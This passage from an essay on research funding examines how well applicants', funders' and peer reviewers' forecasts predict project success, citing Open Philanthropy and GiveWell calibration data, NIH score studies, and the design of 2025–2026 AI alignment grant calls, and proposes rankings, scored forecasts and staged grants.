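Promised finishing dates deserve almost no weight, because investigators' optimism about deadlines barely predicted whether they would meet them. Even in Benjamin and colleagues' larger set of registered trials, only 27 percent finished on time. A funder could ask applicants for the planned and actual end dates of their last few projects and budget for a similar delay.

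### Funders' own forecasts

A funder that discounts the applicant's judgment has to rely more on its own, and two funders have tested theirs and published the results. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began recording its staff's forecasts in 2016. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, explains that staff who recommend a grant can add predictions about it, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee will have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. The table groups Open Philanthropy's published counts.

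| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| Above 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 33% |
| Above 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 53% |
| Above 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 67% |
| Above 80% | 49 | 80% |

The staff were much better calibrated than the clinical investigators. Their main lapse was in predictions above 90 percent, of which only five of eight came true. Their average Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Their discrimination was modest, with a likelihood ratio of 2.0 for forecasts above 50 percent and 0.5 for the rest, not far from the investigators' 1.65 and 0.45. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the internal guide to forecasting, suspected that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on how little they know, but that better discrimination takes research into each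 question.

These figures may overstate how well the staff predicted. The person who made a prediction usually also decided whether it had come true, and 602 of the 1,345 predictions that had come due had not been scored true or false. Many of the predictions concerned ordinary events such as hiring, and one was about whether the staff themselves would want to renew the grant. Almost all the predictions were also about grants the organization went on to make, so they can't show whether the proposals it rejected would have done worse.

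The 2022 review is the only one mentioned on Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* page, and apparently no newer one exists. Coefficient Giving stopped running a separate fund for forecasting projects in March 2026, but its grantmakers still make predictions about their grants.

GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for highly cost-effective charities, got similar results from a smaller set. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 that GiveWell researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Events the researchers considered likely happened slightly less often than they expected, and events they considered unlikely happened slightly more often. They also noticed that they and the organizations GiveWell funds were often too optimistic about timelines. In one case, they predicted what a cost-effectiveness estimate would show by April 2023, but they didn't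 have enough new data by then to update it.

### What peer-review scores predict

Public funders rely mostly on panels of experts. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, each application receives a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). Two analyses of largely the same grants reached opposite conclusions about these scores.

A 2015 study in *Science* covered 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. It compared applications from the same field and year by applicants with similar records. Those that reviewers scored about 10 points worse had 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer papers, so reviewers had apparently noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' past work did not show.

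Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. They were barely better than guessing at predicting which grants would receive more citations than the median (AUC 0.54). Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 percent produced no citations.

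The two analyses disagree partly because Fang and colleagues dropped the weaker applications, which are the easiest to tell apart from strong ones. They also asked a different question, which was how well scores distinguish individual grants. In their data, a score 10 points better went with about 96 more citations on average, but the standard deviation among grants with similar scores was about 600. With more than 100,000 grants, that difference is clear in the averages, but it helps little in choosing between two proposals. Fang and colleagues also could not adjust the citations for the year of the grant. This adds variation that no reviewer could have predicted and probably makes the scores look somewhat worse than they are.

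Both analyses leave out rejected applications, and both measure citations, which are a poor guide to whether an idea was right. In both, the very best scores were informative about citations. The 2015 analysis found the steepest differences among those scores, and in the later one, grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest.

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue for a modified lottery, in which reviewers pick out the sound proposals and funders choose among those at random. The Health Research Council of New Zealand already used one for its Explorer Grants. A lottery would make exaggeration less rewarding, because once a proposal is judged sound, the applicant gains nothing by sounding surer than the others. But a funder that drew lots among the top 20 percent would lose the benefit of any ability reviewers have to identify the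 very best proposals.

### When an unlikely project is worth funding

A low chance of success can still justify a grant. *Hits-Based Giving*, a 2016 essay by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths, while the other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Each prevents 500 deaths on average, so the organization considers them equally promising. It wrote that it was open to funding work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail, and that it expected a few enormous successes to make up for many failures. Its examples of such successes include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the birth control pill.

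An applicant's confidence changes how valuable success must be to justify a grant. If a $1 million grant has a 10 percent chance of success, success must be worth at least $10 million to justify the cost. A confident applicant lowers this threshold to about $6.5 million, and a doubtful one raises it to $21 million. That is roughly a threefold difference, whereas two sensible people could easily disagree a hundredfold about the value of a new research method. A funder should therefore spend more effort checking the value of success than reading the applicant's tone.

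Errors in small probabilities can badly distort such calculations. If the true chance is 1 percent instead of 10, the grant is worth a tenth of what the funder thought, and the funder will be slow to learn this from experience. A funder whose first 20 long shots all failed could not conclude much, because that would happen 12 percent of the time even if each had a 10 percent chance. The historical examples can't settle the matter either, since, as the 2016 essay concedes, nobody knows how many failures there were for each success. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases.

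Another argument for backing unlikely ideas comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better if some of its members pursue an approach that most of them rightly consider less promising. Suppose ten teams are working on a problem. Approach A has a 70 percent chance of being workable, and approach B has a 20 percent chance. If an approach is workable, each team that tries it has a 50 percent chance of solving the problem. With all ten teams on A, the chance that someone succeeds is 70 percent. Moving three of them to B raises it to 75 percent, because seven teams are nearly as likely as ten to find a solution through A if A is workable.

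If every team followed the evidence, they would all choose approach A, which looks more promising, and none would try B. Kitcher pointed out that the desire for credit can draw some scientists to the unpopular approach, because they would have fewer rivals there. Overconfidence can have the same effect, since a team that wrongly gives B an 80 percent chance of success will gladly work on it. A funder may then be right to pay for the team's work while rejecting its estimate. That decision depends on how many others are already trying the approach, which the funder cannot learn from an applicant's confidence.

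Disagreement among reviewers may help identify such projects. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments*, found that scientists prefer to fund projects on which reviewers disagree, and that this preference is strongest among those who know the topic best. However, the preference doesn't show that these projects turn out better.

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined whether the NIH is less likely to renew risky grants, using decisions on 103,164 grant periods. It measured risk in four ways, including how far the researchers had moved from their earlier work. Depending on the measure, the renewal rate was 4 to 11 percentage points lower for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth. When risky grants were renewed, patents cited the resulting papers more often, as we would expect if those grants had to meet a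 higher standard. But Azoulay and Greenblatt note that some of this caution may be justified, because researchers may propose risky projects out of overconfidence.

### When confidence outlasts the evidence

If funders rely on overconfident people to explore unlikely ideas, those people may not stop when an idea fails. Zeeman and Voevodsky, for instance, each spent years believing something false. Kitcher's argument supports putting a few teams on approach B, but not keeping them there whatever they find. Suppose B has a 20 percent chance of being workable, then fails a test that a workable approach would fail 20 percent of the time and an unworkable one 80 percent of the time. Its chance of being workable drops to 6 percent, and the money might do more good on a third approach.

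A hypothetical program shows how expensive this can be. It receives 100 proposals, of which 10 would work, and each project costs $300,000 to complete. Of that, $50,000 pays for an early test, which 90 percent of the proposals that would work pass, along with 30 percent of those that wouldn't.

| Policy | Total cost | Expected successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for all 100 projects in full | $30 million | 10 | $3.0 million |
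| Stop every project that fails the test | $14 million | 9 | $1.6 million |
| Continue half of those that fail | $22 million | 9.5 | $2.3 million |

Stopping the 64 failed projects loses one good idea but more than halves the cost. If confident researchers persuade the funder to continue half of them, the program spends another $8 million for an expected gain of half a success, or $16 million per success. In this example, researchers' confidence before the test wastes very little money, and most of the waste comes from researchers who stay just as confident after a bad result.

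### What alignment funders ask

In the published instructions for the two main alignment calls of 2025, funders did not ask applicants how likely their projects were to succeed. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* announced about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and those who advanced supplied their research plans, organizational structure, timeline and budget. Open Philanthropy is open to long shots in principle, but it set a high standard for "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning entirely new research agendas for controlling AI far more capable than people.

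The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other call with partners from government, industry and philanthropy. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, assessors judged first-stage proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness, and whether the team and its resources were likely to deliver. Applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, and up to 500 more for deliverables and a timeline. The feasibility criterion included "potential risks and mitigation strategies", so applicants had a reason to mention what could go wrong but not to quantify those risks. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, and that a similar program was unlikely in 2026.

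Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to start new AI safety organizations, emphasizes the founders and looks for "the drive and vision to build something from nothing". Drive probably helps a founder, but assessors reading a short application may find it hard to distinguish from overconfidence.

These calls therefore collect detailed timelines but no probabilities for the main result, even though clinical investigators predicted main results moderately well and timelines very badly.

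### Designing a better application

Funders could easily ask each applicant to rank two or three ideas. Applicants would then have to choose between ideas they could otherwise all call excellent. Conference authors' rankings of their own papers show that such rankings can be informative, although those papers were finished. For early ideas, Berg's experiments suggest also considering the second choice, since it often turned out best after longer work. Funders should say whether to rank ideas by their chance of success or by the value of succeeding, since applicants might otherwise rank them by what they would enjoy working on.

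A funder could also ask for probabilities and score them later. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty in principle. An applicant who privately gives a project a 40 percent chance can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so and 0.40 by claiming 80 percent. But a grant is worth far more to most people than a good forecasting score, and few researchers win enough grants to build a meaningful record. The funder could remove the incentive to exaggerate by asking for forecasts just after it announces its decisions. Those forecasts would come too late to affect the current round, but after a few years they would give the funder its own base rate and likelihood ratio to use instead of figures borrowed from clinical trials.

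Outside forecasters have no grant to win, but a funder would still have to shrink their average forecast, given the optimism that DellaVigna and Vivalt found. GiveWell posted some of its questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and offered $2,250 in prizes for the most useful comments. It reported that commenters provided kinds of information its researchers had not seen before. That suggests outsiders' reasons may be worth paying for even when their forecasts aren't accurate, though many applicants would object to a funder publishing their unproven ideas.

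Staged grants depend least on anyone's forecast, because the funder pays for a small test before deciding whether to fund the rest. The Alignment Project works partly this way, since UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, subject to milestone reports. Whether this saves money depends on the milestones, because a team can hire two researchers and finish a dataset on schedule even if its central idea is false. A useful milestone is a result that would probably come out differently if the idea were wrong. The applicant and funder should agree on that milestone, and on what they will do if the result is bad, before the money arrives.

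Staging has drawbacks too. Frequent reviews take time and may push researchers toward ideas that produce quick results. Some good ideas will also fail an early test, as one in ten did in the hypothetical program. For work that can't produce results for several years, such as an attempt at a difficult theorem, a funder may have to accept the whole risk at the start and limit the size of the grant instead.
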